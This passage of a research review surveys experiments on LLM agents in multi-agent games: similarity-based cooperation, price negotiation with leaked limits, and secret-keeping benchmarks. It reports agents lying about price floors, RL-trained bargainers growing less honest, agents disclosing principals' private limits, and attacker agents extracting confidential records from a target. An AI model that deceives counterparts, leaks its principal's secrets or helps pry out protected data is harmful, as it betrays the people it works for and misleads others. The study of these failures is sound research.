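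The split made the groups worse at their task. Groups with true labels took about 40 per cent more rounds to elect a leader and generated about 80 per cent more text. In the removal game with 12 agents, they succeeded 61 per cent as often as groups without labels. They also answered fewer difficult science questions correctly when they had to elect a leader to answer. The match may be stronger in the removal game simply because agents that must agree on whom to keep, and know nothing else about one another, find the label a convenient way to choose.

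This was a coordination failure, not exploitation. But the agents gave more weight to votes from peers with the same label as their own, even when the label was false. In a game where an agent had something to gain, it could plausibly use a false label to get others to listen to it. Del Giudice and colleagues did not test such a game, and they used only fairly small open-weight models.

They recommend hiding model names from the agents but leaving them visible to the software that coordinates the group. That works when one company runs all the agents. Agents from different companies often have no common coordinator, and each side may have good reason to want to know whom it is dealing with.

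### Cooperating because the other agent is similar

Although labels split groups that had every reason to work together, information about a co-player can raise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where agents have a reason to defect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their co-player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, before they played one round of the game. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

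For six of the models, cooperation rose steadily with the score: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated once the score reached 60 to 80 per cent, depending on the model. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, and never cooperated at 100 per cent. Each rate is based on only ten answers, so the small differences mean little.

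The models' reasoning suggests that they mostly cooperated out of self-interest. If two agents nearly always choose alike, an agent that defects will probably meet defection, and one that cooperates will probably meet cooperation. Kundu and colleagues turn this into a formal model. Suppose two agents are cooperating under the usual payoffs and one considers defecting. With probability b the other makes the same switch and both get 1, and otherwise the defector gets 5. The expected payoff from defecting is then b + 5(1 − b) = 5 − 4b, which is less than the 3 from cooperating when b is above one half. If both are defecting, switching to cooperation has an expected payoff of 3b, which is more than the 1 from continuing to defect when b is above one third.

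Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. Under evidential decision theory, an agent's own choice is evidence of what a similar agent will do, so the agent should cooperate if the similarity is high enough. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice matter, and since neither agent's choice affects the other's, the agent should defect at any similarity score. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning tended to follow the causal view. Similarity does not guarantee cooperation in practice. Anthropic found that its agents all settled on the same strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, and all defected at the same time.

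The bigger problem for an agent's principal is that most of the models relied on the score almost regardless of its stated source. Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from one of ten sources, ranging from tests of moral reasoning to dice rolls and coin tosses. Gemini and Claude cooperated because of scores described as based on random noise. Only DeepSeek and Gemma discounted such scores, and they still cooperated in about 25 and 67 per cent of cases respectively when the score was 100 per cent. Some models cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable. Anyone who can supply a convincing score can therefore get these models to cooperate and then exploit them by defecting.

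A truthful similarity score can do the same damage. When the researchers compared five models' answers on standard tests, the similarity scores were 62 per cent or higher on everything except a very hard knowledge exam, on which the answers differed widely. When the models judged similarity themselves by reading each other's explanations, they gave high scores even on that exam. Giving the models these real scores recovered up to about 72 per cent of the gains from cooperation when the researchers calculated the scores, and up to 80 per cent when the models did. But these figures are averages over all pairs, including those with GPT-5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score. A high score encourages Gemini to cooperate, so an accurate score would leave it with nothing when paired with GPT-5.4 mini. Agreement on moral questions or personality tests is weak evidence that two models will also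 agree on whether to cooperate.

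## Bargaining experiments with private information

An agent can also lose by truthfully revealing private information. When two agents negotiate a price, the most important fact to hide is usually the principal's reservation price.

### How a leaked limit becomes a loss

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a bag of rice. The seller could get $1.00 for it on the open market, and the buyer would have to pay $2.00 there. Any price in between leaves both better off, and $1.50 divides the $1.00 gain evenly. When neither knows the other's limit, pushing hard is risky, because a buyer who holds out for $1.30 loses the deal if the seller's floor turns out to be $1.40.

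Suppose the seller learns that the buyer would pay up to $2.00. The seller can ask for $1.95 and refuse to lower the price, because a buyer who cares only about money would rather save five cents than nothing. The leak then costs the buyer 45 cents compared with an even split. In the same way, a buyer who learns that the seller would accept as little as $1.00 can push the price down towards that amount.

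Even so, the buyer who pays $1.95 ends up five cents above its safe payoff, which is what it would get by walking away and buying on the market. An agent that keeps to its limit can't fall below its safe payoff, even if the limit leaks. To find out whether a leak cost the agent money, a researcher has to compare the price it got with the price it would have got by keeping quiet.

Agents can reveal a price limit without stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes a buyer, Alice, whose offers rise in large steps and then level off, so a sophisticated seller can infer that her budget is close to $3,000. A buyer agent's wording can also give clues, because it depends on what its principal told it. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) explains that sellers would want to read such clues because an estimate of what one customer would pay lets them set a personal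 price, whereas without one they have to charge everyone the same.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much an agent loses by revealing its limit to an opponent that always exploits it. Agents negotiated for a person against a scripted opponent over matters such as refunds and medical bills. If an agent stated its limit, the script offered exactly that amount and never improved the offer. A simple rule-based agent that kept its limit secret captured 70 per cent of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the agent captured none of the gain.

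Liu also tested 17 open-weight models, which stated their principal's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. The fall from 70 per cent to nothing is a worst case, because Liu made the script harsher than today's language-model negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit even when they know it.

### What agents do when they know the limit

The evidence for that failure comes mainly from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, who had five models bargain with copies of themselves over ten cheap goods, such as rice, salt and bananas, with new random limits in each trial. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously named prices, and each sent a message. They traded at the midpoint as soon as the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

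The researchers varied whether both agents, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither knew the other's exact limit. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew only the range it lay in. The effect of a leak is the difference in results between trials where one agent knew the other's limit and trials where neither did. The table shows each side's share of the gain from trade, counting failed deals as zero.

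| Model | Buyer's share, neither limit known (%) | Buyer's share, seller knows buyer's limit (%) | Seller's share, neither limit known (%) | Seller's share, buyer knows seller's limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 70 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52 | 69 | 46 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | 66 | 51 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 59 | 56 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40 | 58 | 60 | 64 |

In all ten comparisons, an agent did better when the other side knew its limit. Buyers did 15 to 18 points better and sellers 5 to 21, although game theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain.

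Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent opens with an extreme price and the informed agent concedes towards it. The uninformed agents got the larger share, so their other explanation for the uneven prices, that credulous uninformed agents concede too much, can't be right. Informed agents plausibly concede because they know both limits, so they can see the fair middle and aim for it. When both agents knew both limits, each got between 43 and 57 per cent.

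The informed agents did try to mislead. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five bargainers, judged how honest agents were about their own limits on a scale from 0 to 4. An outright lie scored 0, a misleading but technically true claim scored 1, and withholding information scored 2. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. Miceli-Barone and colleagues don't report how often agents misled, but they say outright lies were rare, so even the highest average implies that at least about three quarters of the agents scored 1 or below. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers were less honest than buyers in every model.

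The judge also scored how readily the uninformed agents believed what they were told, where 2 meant evaluating claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. They averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, so they were mildly credulous, but they still came out ahead. Individual lies could still benefit the liar. In one trial, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread told the buyer that it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the gain from the trade.

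Honesty could also be harmless. A GPT-5.2 seller truthfully told a buyer that $1.20 was its "bare-minimum" for two pounds of bananas. A seller has no reason to understate its floor, so the buyer could safely have treated $1.20 as the most it needed to pay. Instead, the buyer raised its bid from $1.40 to $1.55, and the deal closed at that price, five cents below an even split.

The rules may have protected the agents whose limits were known. With simultaneous offers and a midpoint price, neither side could make a take-it-or-leave-it final offer. The researchers report similar results from preliminary trials with alternating offers, but they didn't run those at scale.

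### Training agents to bargain harder

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The reward was the model's share of the gain from trade, or zero if it made no deal. They used two training algorithms and compared each trained agent with the untrained model on identical trials.

A trained buyer that knew the seller's floor lowered the price by 29 to 46 per cent of the gain from trade (29 to 46 cents in the rice example), but one that didn't know it managed only 12 to 21 per cent. This suggests that training can teach a model to use its knowledge of the other side's limit, which untrained models waste, although the largest cuts came in the same condition the buyers had trained in. Trained sellers raised the price by 33 to 49 per cent of the gain, and knowing the buyer's limit made little difference,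 so they seem to have learned to demand more from every buyer.

One of the two trained sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer had been getting 63 per cent of the gain and now lost about 3 per cent on average, so it would have done better to refuse every deal and buy on the market. The seller's aggression also lowered its deal rate by 28 percentage points.

Training also reduced honesty, although nothing in the reward favoured lying. The trained buyers' honesty scores fell by about 0.35 points and the sellers' by 0.44 and 0.72 in the conditions they trained in. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour in most conditions, and the pair closed fewer deals. In one such trial, the messages were bland, with the seller proposing to "discuss a mutually agreeable deal" over a bag of salt, but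 the buyer agreed to pay $6.50, above its limit of $6.17. A monitor that read only the messages might have missed that the buyer had exceeded its limit.

### Sellers that give away their floor

In Miceli-Barone's main comparison, the researchers told one agent the other's limit. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found agents that revealed their own limits. They had each of four small OpenAI models negotiate a house sale with a copy of itself 100 times. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People in the same role-play typically settled at $230,000.

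Sellers running on some models often disclosed their floor early, against their instructions. Shah and colleagues name these models but don't count how often this happened. The models they name differ between a version with free conversation and one in which the agents exchanged only numerical offers.

| Seller's model | Conversation: often disclosed early? | Conversation: median price ($) | Numbers only: often disclosed early? | Numbers only: median price ($) |
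|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 225,000 | Yes | 225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Yes | 228,500 | Not named | 228,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not named | 225,000 | Yes | 225,000 |
| GPT-o4-mini | Yes | 226,300 | Not named | 226,000 |

Three models disclosed their private information in one version but not in the other, and their prices hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini sold at its floor price in both versions. The AI sellers did worse than people, but disclosure doesn't seem to be the main reason.

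The buyers' behaviour offers another explanation. Buyers on all four models centred their offers on $225,000, the seller's floor, whether or not the seller had disclosed it. The paper's buyer instructions for a related experiment, in which one side has more bargaining power, set a target price of $225,000. If the main experiment gave buyers the same target, they were pressing for the seller's floor from the start without having been told what it was.

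### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered. The researchers gave one side, both sides or neither a ranked list of what the other cared about. A skilled negotiator could use the list to give way on terms it cared little about and demand something valuable in return.

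Each agent's result is on a scale from 0, where it might as well walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14 |

In the reported results, telling the seller the buyer's priorities helped the buyer and, if anything, hurt the seller. These results appear to cover only completed deals, which makes the buyer's gain look larger than it was. If each failed negotiation counts as zero, neither side benefited. The buyer's average is 0.57 when neither side is informed and 0.56 when only the seller is, while the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

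The agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly in their written reasoning, but failed in the bargaining. Sellers moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted without gaining on their own priorities in return. Sellers that conceded on the car model or the interior received nearly the same price as sellers that got what they wanted on those issues. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

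Cosentino and colleagues required each agent to state, before every offer, what it would give up and what it wanted in exchange. Informed agents then failed to reach a deal 20 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent, and their deals were no more efficient.

These results are about revealing a ranking of priorities, which is less dangerous than revealing a reservation price. If each side knows which terms matter most to the other, both can gain by trading terms. Knowing the other side's price limit mostly helps a negotiator get a better price at the other side's expense.

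### Newer models and exact values

Newer models do respond to exact information, but in different ways. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, bargain over a single good against copies of themselves. In one condition the agents knew only whether a profitable deal existed, and in another both knew the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value. An even split scored 1, a lopsided split scored lower, and a failed deal scored 0.

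With up to six messages per negotiation, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.71 without the exact figures and 0.83 with them. Having the figures lowered GPT-5.1's score by 0.20 to 0.57 and Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. A score of 0.17 is about what the agents would get if one took 95 per cent of the gain in every deal, though failed deals also lower the score. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains evenly when it had the exact figures.

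Under these rules, an agent had more to lose if the other side knew its limit than in Miceli-Barone's experiment. The agents took turns, and the last message could only accept or reject, so the agent making the final offer could in theory claim almost everything if it knew the other side's limit. But both agents knew both limits, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of only one side's limit leaking.

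Exact information could also reduce the joint gain. When GPT-6 Sol agents exchanged bundles of goods, they captured 98 per cent of the possible joint gain if they knew only which goods the other preferred, and 91 per cent if they knew exactly how much the other valued each one. Agents on several models used the exact values to make counteroffers that reduced the other side's gain by more than they raised their own. Claude Sonnet 5 agents, however, improved from 72 to 86 per cent with the same extra information.

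### Differences between developers in a supply-chain game

Most of these experiments paired a model with a copy of itself. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, also paired models from different developers. A manufacturer that made units for $30 each negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a retailer that sold them for $60 each. Only the retailer knew whether expected demand was high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The best contract is worth about $2,160 to the pair if demand is high and $960 if it is low, so a manufacturer that learns demand is high can ask for a larger payment.

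The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. In the main self-play experiment, the agents agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gain. They took 2.98 rounds on average, while ideally rational agents would need 1.25. According to the prompts, each agent's profit shrank with every round, so with a factor of 0.9, for example, a deal in round three was worth 81 per cent of the same deal in round one. The agents lost 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gain through delay. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, because a round between agents takes only seconds and a real company would lose that much only if each round also had to wait for something slow, such as human approval.

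Buyers with high demand had reason to hide it, but they revealed it truthfully in 48 per cent of their turns on average and pretended to have low demand in only 4 per cent. They still kept 56 per cent of the gain, about 13 points more than rational play would have given them. As in the other experiments, the side with reason to hide its information lost little by revealing it, although these averages can't show how much it lost from any single disclosure.

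In self-play, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's. The next table shows the buyer's share when the strongest model from each developer bargained with itself and with the others.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys (%) | Gemini 3 Pro buys (%) | Qwen3-Max buys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38 | 54 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 54 | 61 |
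| Qwen3-Max | 66 | 79 | 91 |

A self-play result reflects both a model's strength as a buyer and its weakness as a seller, so a company that saw only self-play results could misjudge how a buyer would do against other models. Qwen3-Max is a strong buyer and a weak seller. Its buyer took 91 per cent in self-play but about 60 per cent from the other two sellers. The GPT-5.2 buyer did badly in self-play but took 66 per cent from a Qwen seller.

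Liang and Xu rank Gemini as the strongest model in mixed pairs, partly because its buyers averaged 67 per cent. That average includes deals with Qwen sellers, who gave away the most, while the Qwen buyers' average in mixed pairs does not. Against the same seller, a Qwen buyer always got more than a Gemini buyer. Qwen buyers also bargained for longer, between four and five rounds in mixed pairs, so their advantage would shrink where delay reduces payoffs.

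The instructions mattered even more than the developer. Swapping which developer's model was the buyer and which the seller moved the buyer's share by 7 to 18 points. In the same mixed pairs, the buyer averaged 81 per cent when the prompts made it patient and the seller impatient, and 46 per cent when they did the reverse. Both agents knew how patient the other was, so a principal's urgency, unlike the limits in Miceli-Barone's main experiment, did cost its agent money when the other side knew about it. Some of the effect may come from the impatient agent's own haste. (The study included no Claude models.)

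### Weak bargainers and exploited cooperators

The Qwen3-Max seller did better against a Gemini buyer than its 21 per cent share of the gain suggests. It earned $315 per deal on average, compared with $131 when it sold to its own copy and nothing if it had walked away. It lost out only compared with a stronger seller, such as GPT-5.2, which earned $711 from the same buyer.

Misplaced trust doesn't seem to explain the result. When Liang and Xu removed the messages and let the agents exchange only numbers, the split between two Qwen3-Max agents didn't change detectably. As a seller, the model usually added a margin to its costs and settled in little more than two rounds. Training it to doubt what buyers say would probably not help much, but instructing it to open higher and hold out longer might.

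In 19 per cent of negotiations, models in the study's weakest tier agreed to a contract that lost money for one party, mostly because they miscalculated revenue. One buyer proposed paying $2,400 for goods that would bring in about $2,161. A simple automated check on profit would catch such errors, whoever the other party was.

A tester can tell an exploited agent from a weak one by replaying the same negotiation with one thing changed. Liu added the disclosing sentence to an otherwise identical agent. If the price gets worse, the disclosure caused the loss. If an agent gets the same poor price whether or not it reveals its limit, as GPT-4o-mini did when selling the house, the problem is its bargaining.

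The opponent in such a replay matters as much as the agent. Most untrained models in these experiments failed to exploit a limit they knew, so a test against them can make an agent that leaks its limit look safe. But Liu's script did so with only a fixed rule of offering the limit and holding there. Any company that wants its agent to profit from leaks could add the same rule in ordinary code, without waiting for a better model.

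## Tests of whether agents keep secrets from other agents

In a two-sided negotiation, an agent can protect its reservation price by never mentioning it. Silence does more harm in a group, because the agent's partners may need some of what it knows, but one of them may be a rival.

### One hint for an ally and a rival

*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests whether a model can hint at a secret to an ally without revealing it to a rival. The model is given a category, a list of up to 12 words and which word on the list is secret, and writes a single message of one to five words. The ally, a second model, is given the secret and has to pick out the real message from among five decoys, which a program drew from a word database without access to the secret. The rival, a third model, sees the message but isn't given the secret, and has to guess it from the list. If the secret is "hat", for example,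 "rabbit" is a good hint, because someone who knows the secret will think of a magician, while someone who doesn't has little reason to pick "hat".

The hint's usefulness is the probability that the ally assigns to the real message, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 100. Leakage is the probability that the rival assigns to the secret word, rescaled in the same way. If the ally is 90 per cent sure of the right message out of six, usefulness is (0.90 − 1/6)/(1 − 1/6), or 88. If the rival is 40 per cent sure of the right word out of 12, leakage is (0.40 − 1/12)/(1 − 1/12), or 35. The combined score multiplies usefulness by one minus leakage, 0.88 × 0.65, which gives 57. A hint scores near zero if it doesn't help the ally or if it reveals the secret to the rival.

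The table shows averages over 1,394 secrets, 117 of them in the row for people. Models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba took turns as the two readers.

| Source of the hint | Developer | Usefulness | Leakage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Google | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| Llama-4 Scout | Meta | 95 | 67 | 29 |
| Synonym of the category | – | 31 | 8 | 28 |
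| Mixtral-8x22B | Mistral | 97 | 71 | 27 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 91 | 68 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 99 | 75 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 72 | 57 | 18 |
| Synonym of the secret | – | 76 | 71 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Random word | – | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Avsian and Heck plot how useful hints are to the ally against how much they leak to the rival, and draw a curve through the best trade-offs they observed. For most models, the ally understands almost every hint and the rival understands most of them, which places these models at one end of the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 fall short of the curve because their hints leaked more than those of Gemma-3 and Llama-4 Scout and helped the ally less. A hint that only restates the category outscored all but two of the models.

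The developer is a poor guide to the score. Google trained both the best-scoring model and the worst. (Gemini 3.1 Pro did barely better than random words, which may reflect a technical fault in the test.)

The gap between models and people is probably smaller than it looks, because the two received different instructions. The models' prompt told them to hint strongly at the secret and to think about what set it apart from the other words, which partly explains their high leakage. The instructions for people told them to avoid naming the secret's most distinctive feature if that would make it easy to guess. People also had three attempts at each secret, and Avsian and Heck counted only the best one, while each model had a single attempt.

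Asking the models to think first mostly shifted the balance between usefulness and secrecy without improving both. GPT-5.4's usefulness rose from 63 to 84 and its leakage from 50 to 68, so its combined score hardly changed. A two-step method, in which the model writes a hint and then a second hint based on the first, cut Gemma-3's leakage from 59 to 26. Its usefulness also fell, from 92 to 63, but its combined score rose to 41.

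A hint also leaks more to a rival that is better at interpreting it. Claude's hints scored 57 for leakage when the Mistral model played the rival and 77 when the Llama model did. A company that tests its agent against a weak rival will underestimate how much a stronger one can work out.

### A rival hidden in the group

*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2026) uses The Chameleon, the party game that inspired SNEAK. Unlike in SNEAK, players have to work out who the rival is. Four players see a list of 16 words, and all but one of them, the chameleon, know which word is secret. The other three don't know who the chameleon is. Each player in turn says one word, and then all four vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if they vote for the wrong player, or if they catch it and it then guesses the secret word in one try.

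The three allies can win 23 per cent of the time without using the secret. If they agree beforehand to say something meaningless and vote for whoever spoke first, they catch the chameleon one time in four, and it then guesses the secret wrong 15 times in 16.

The three allies always ran on the same model. The table combines games against a GPT-5 chameleon with games against a chameleon running on the allies' model, which appear in a longer report with the same title by Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025). Each figure comes from at most 100 games, so differences of a few points mean little.

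| Allies' model | Allies win against their own model (%) | Allies win against GPT-5 (%) | Allies catch GPT-5 (%) | GPT-5 guesses the word once caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 3 | 45 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1 | 43 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 6 | 35 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 5 | 29 | 82 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11 | 2 | 23 | 91 |

GPT-5 allies were the best at catching the chameleon but lost every game, because the hints that let them recognise one another also revealed the secret word. Most of the information leaked through the first speaker's hint. A GPT-4.1 chameleon guessed the secret word about 85 per cent of the time when shown only that hint, and about 95 per cent of the time when shown all three. One careless ally can therefore give the word away even if the others are careful.

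The longer report also describes a strategy that balances the two aims. Suppose the list has 15 words. The first speaker's hint fits 12 of them, including the secret, and later speakers narrow the set to nine, six and then three. A chameleon that speaks second has to drop three of the 12 words without knowing which is the secret. It has a one in four chance of dropping the secret and exposing itself, after which the remaining allies stop giving hints. The chameleon then knows only that the secret is one of the three words it dropped. By the researchers' formula, the strategy gives the allies at least a 33 per cent chance of winning. The models could not have followed it, because it needs prior agreement and more precise hints than ordinary words allow, but it serves as a benchmark for them.

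Telling the models to be cryptic helped little. Llama allies that received this instruction gave the secret away less often, but they also caught the chameleon half as often, and won 7 per cent of games instead of 6. The researchers then found the direction in the model's internal state that tracked how revealing it had been told to be, and pushed the state further along that direction than any instruction had. Llama's win rate against its own model rose to 11 per cent, and Qwen's rose from 11 to 18. Most of this improvement disappeared against GPT-5, a stronger rival, where the same change raised Llama's win rate only to 7 per cent and Qwen's only to 3.

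### Misjudging what a rival can work out

These leaks may happen because models are bad at judging what someone without the secret can infer. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests this with a game in which two allies share four secret keywords. In each round, one ally gives hints that point to three of the keywords in a certain order. The other ally and an eavesdropper both try to work out the order, and the allies lose if the eavesdropper succeeds twice or the other ally fails twice.

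The researchers asked the model giving the hints to predict the eavesdropper's guess. All but one of the models, which included OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7, predicted in nearly every round that the eavesdropper would get the order right, but it did so in only about half. They predicted this even in the first round, when the eavesdropper could only guess at random among 24 possible orders. They seem to have assumed that the eavesdropper knew the keywords, as they did. They also failed to act on this prediction, since a player who expects a rival to understand a hint should choose a different one. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

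### Secrets that matter to the task

An agent can withhold a secret word without harming anyone, but some real tasks are hard to complete without the secret. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 such tasks. A person writes a seed scenario, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expands it into a negotiation among three to seven agents, each with some information it can share and some it should keep private. The model then checks that the scenario contains a real conflict, has a solution and gives a believable reason to keep each secret, and human annotators correct the result.

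In one task, four parties negotiate a plan to connect at least 400 megawatts of renewable power to the grid for no more than $500 million. The head of a power company is hiding an overloaded hub that needs a $200 million repair, which is why she wants public money and a slow timetable. A commissioner needs a quick deal because of a large new project that he is keeping secret. In a run with GPT-5 agents, the commissioner's agent told the power company head's agent that he was under urgent pressure, which presumably made it easier for her to hold out.

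The agents can message one another privately or as a group and make proposals. The task ends when they all accept the same proposal, or after ten rounds. GPT-5 then judges how much of each secret a reader could infer from the conversation. The table shows the share of private items that leaked, fully or in part, and how often the agents reached agreement. In one condition nobody told the agents which items were private, and in the other the prompt listed them and stated a penalty for disclosure.

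| Model | Leaked, private items not listed (%) | Leaked, private items listed (%) | Agreement, not listed (%) | Agreement, listed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 25.0 | 5.3 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7 | 31.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5 | 32.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 50.7 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 | 61.4 | 56.0 | 13.5 | 9.2 |

(The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's leakage despite explicit instructions as 35.1 per cent, but that is the figure for agents without the list.)

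Most of the leakage consisted of hints. With the list, agents disclosed between 5 and 11 per cent of the private items in full. The judge may have overcounted hints, because the questions it answered named the secret, such as whether a reader could infer that a chairman had a personal stake in a project. A real counterpart would have to come up with that suspicion first, which is harder than confirming it.

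Juneja and colleagues also scored the last proposal in each negotiation by the share of the task's requirements that it met. Proposals tended to be better when more information had leaked, which the researchers interpret as a trade-off between privacy and completing the task. GPT-5 is an exception, since it leaked least and generally had the best proposals. Llama 4 Maverick had the worst proposals and barely negotiated, so its fairly low leakage is weak evidence that it keeps secrets well. An earlier version of the benchmark, *MAGPIE* (2025), had 158 tasks and reported agreement in 51 per cent of negotiations, so the very low agreement rates in the later version also seem to depend on how the researchers set up the tasks.

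### What happens in longer conversations

MAGPIE counts leakage cumulatively, so the total never falls from one round to the next. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had often leaked much of their final total by the second or third round, while GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick leaked later. A test that stopped after two rounds would make GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick look safer than they are.

*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a month of interaction among thousands of agents on a social network. OpenAI's models violated privacy in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent on CIMemories, an existing test with a single exchange. The two tests differ in more than length, so longer conversations may not explain the whole increase. Agents were eight times as likely to disclose something sensitive after they had seen another agent do so. Explicit privacy instructions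 reduced the leakage rate, but it stayed above 37 per cent.

### Telling too much and telling too late

An agent that says nothing gets the best score on a test that counts only leaks. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how silence can hurt a team. In its 300 tasks, teams of mostly two or three agents move objects around a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some rooms, knows things that the others don't and can send only a few messages. The researchers kept a task only if agents could complete it when everyone knew everything, so failures should come mainly from how the agents handle what they know.

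On the harder half of the tasks, seven frontier models succeeded between 3 and 8 per cent of the time, and none completed any task in all three attempts. Yet the same models correctly answered 45 per cent of direct questions about what their partners knew.

The researchers examined 40 failures and traced 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven cases, an agent had a fact that a partner needed and passed it on only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In one task, only the first agent knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43. It spent 15 turns on other jobs while a second agent guessed cabinet 40 and sent a third to put the frame there. By the time the first agent shared what it knew, the third had no messages left. The first agent had no reason to hide the cabinet number, so the delay was poor coordination rather than discretion.

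Agents made the opposite mistake in tasks where they also had private goals. In one, the team needed a fridge to be open at the end, but two of the agents had private reasons to want it closed. Both said so in their first message. Juneja and colleagues count such announcements as failures because partners can then block the private goal. That is right from the principal's point of view, but a team that knows about a conflict can plan around it. The success rates measure whether the team completed the task, not how much the announcements hurt the agents that made them.

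### Several agents after one secret

If agents from several companies share a conversation, some of them might work together to get a secret out of another. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group of agents does this better than a single agent. In each of 24 workplace group chats, one agent could look up a confidential record with five protected fields and had clear instructions not to post any of them. Either one attacker or four, all running on Zhipu's GLM 5.2, tried to get it to post them. The four could also plan in a private channel. The single attacker and the group had the same total text budget, which included the group's planning.

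| Target model | Developer | Runs with a leak, one attacker (%) | Runs with a leak, four attackers (%) | Runs in which the target looked up protected data, one attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | NVIDIA | 99.4 | 98.2 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 98.8 | 95.2 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 58.9 | 44.6 | 95.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | Zhipu | 0.6 | 0 | 64.3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |

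The group had no advantage against any of the five targets. A single attacker also got more of the record at once from the two weakest targets, for example 85 per cent of Nemotron's protected fields compared with 68 per cent for the group. The group and the single attacker had equal budgets, whereas agents from separate companies would each bring their own. The experiment therefore shows that a group uses a given budget no better than one agent does, but it doesn't show whether four attackers with four budgets would be more dangerous than one.

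The choice of target made far more difference than the number of attackers. GLM 5.2 often looked up the protected data to do its job and almost never posted it, so a model can use a secret without revealing it. Muse Glimmer's clean record is harder to interpret because it rarely opened the protected data, and the researchers did not measure whether the targets still helped their colleagues. The test included only one model from each developer, and these ranged from 8 billion to 753 billion parameters, so the table can't separate the effects of training and size.

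### Mixed developers and measured losses

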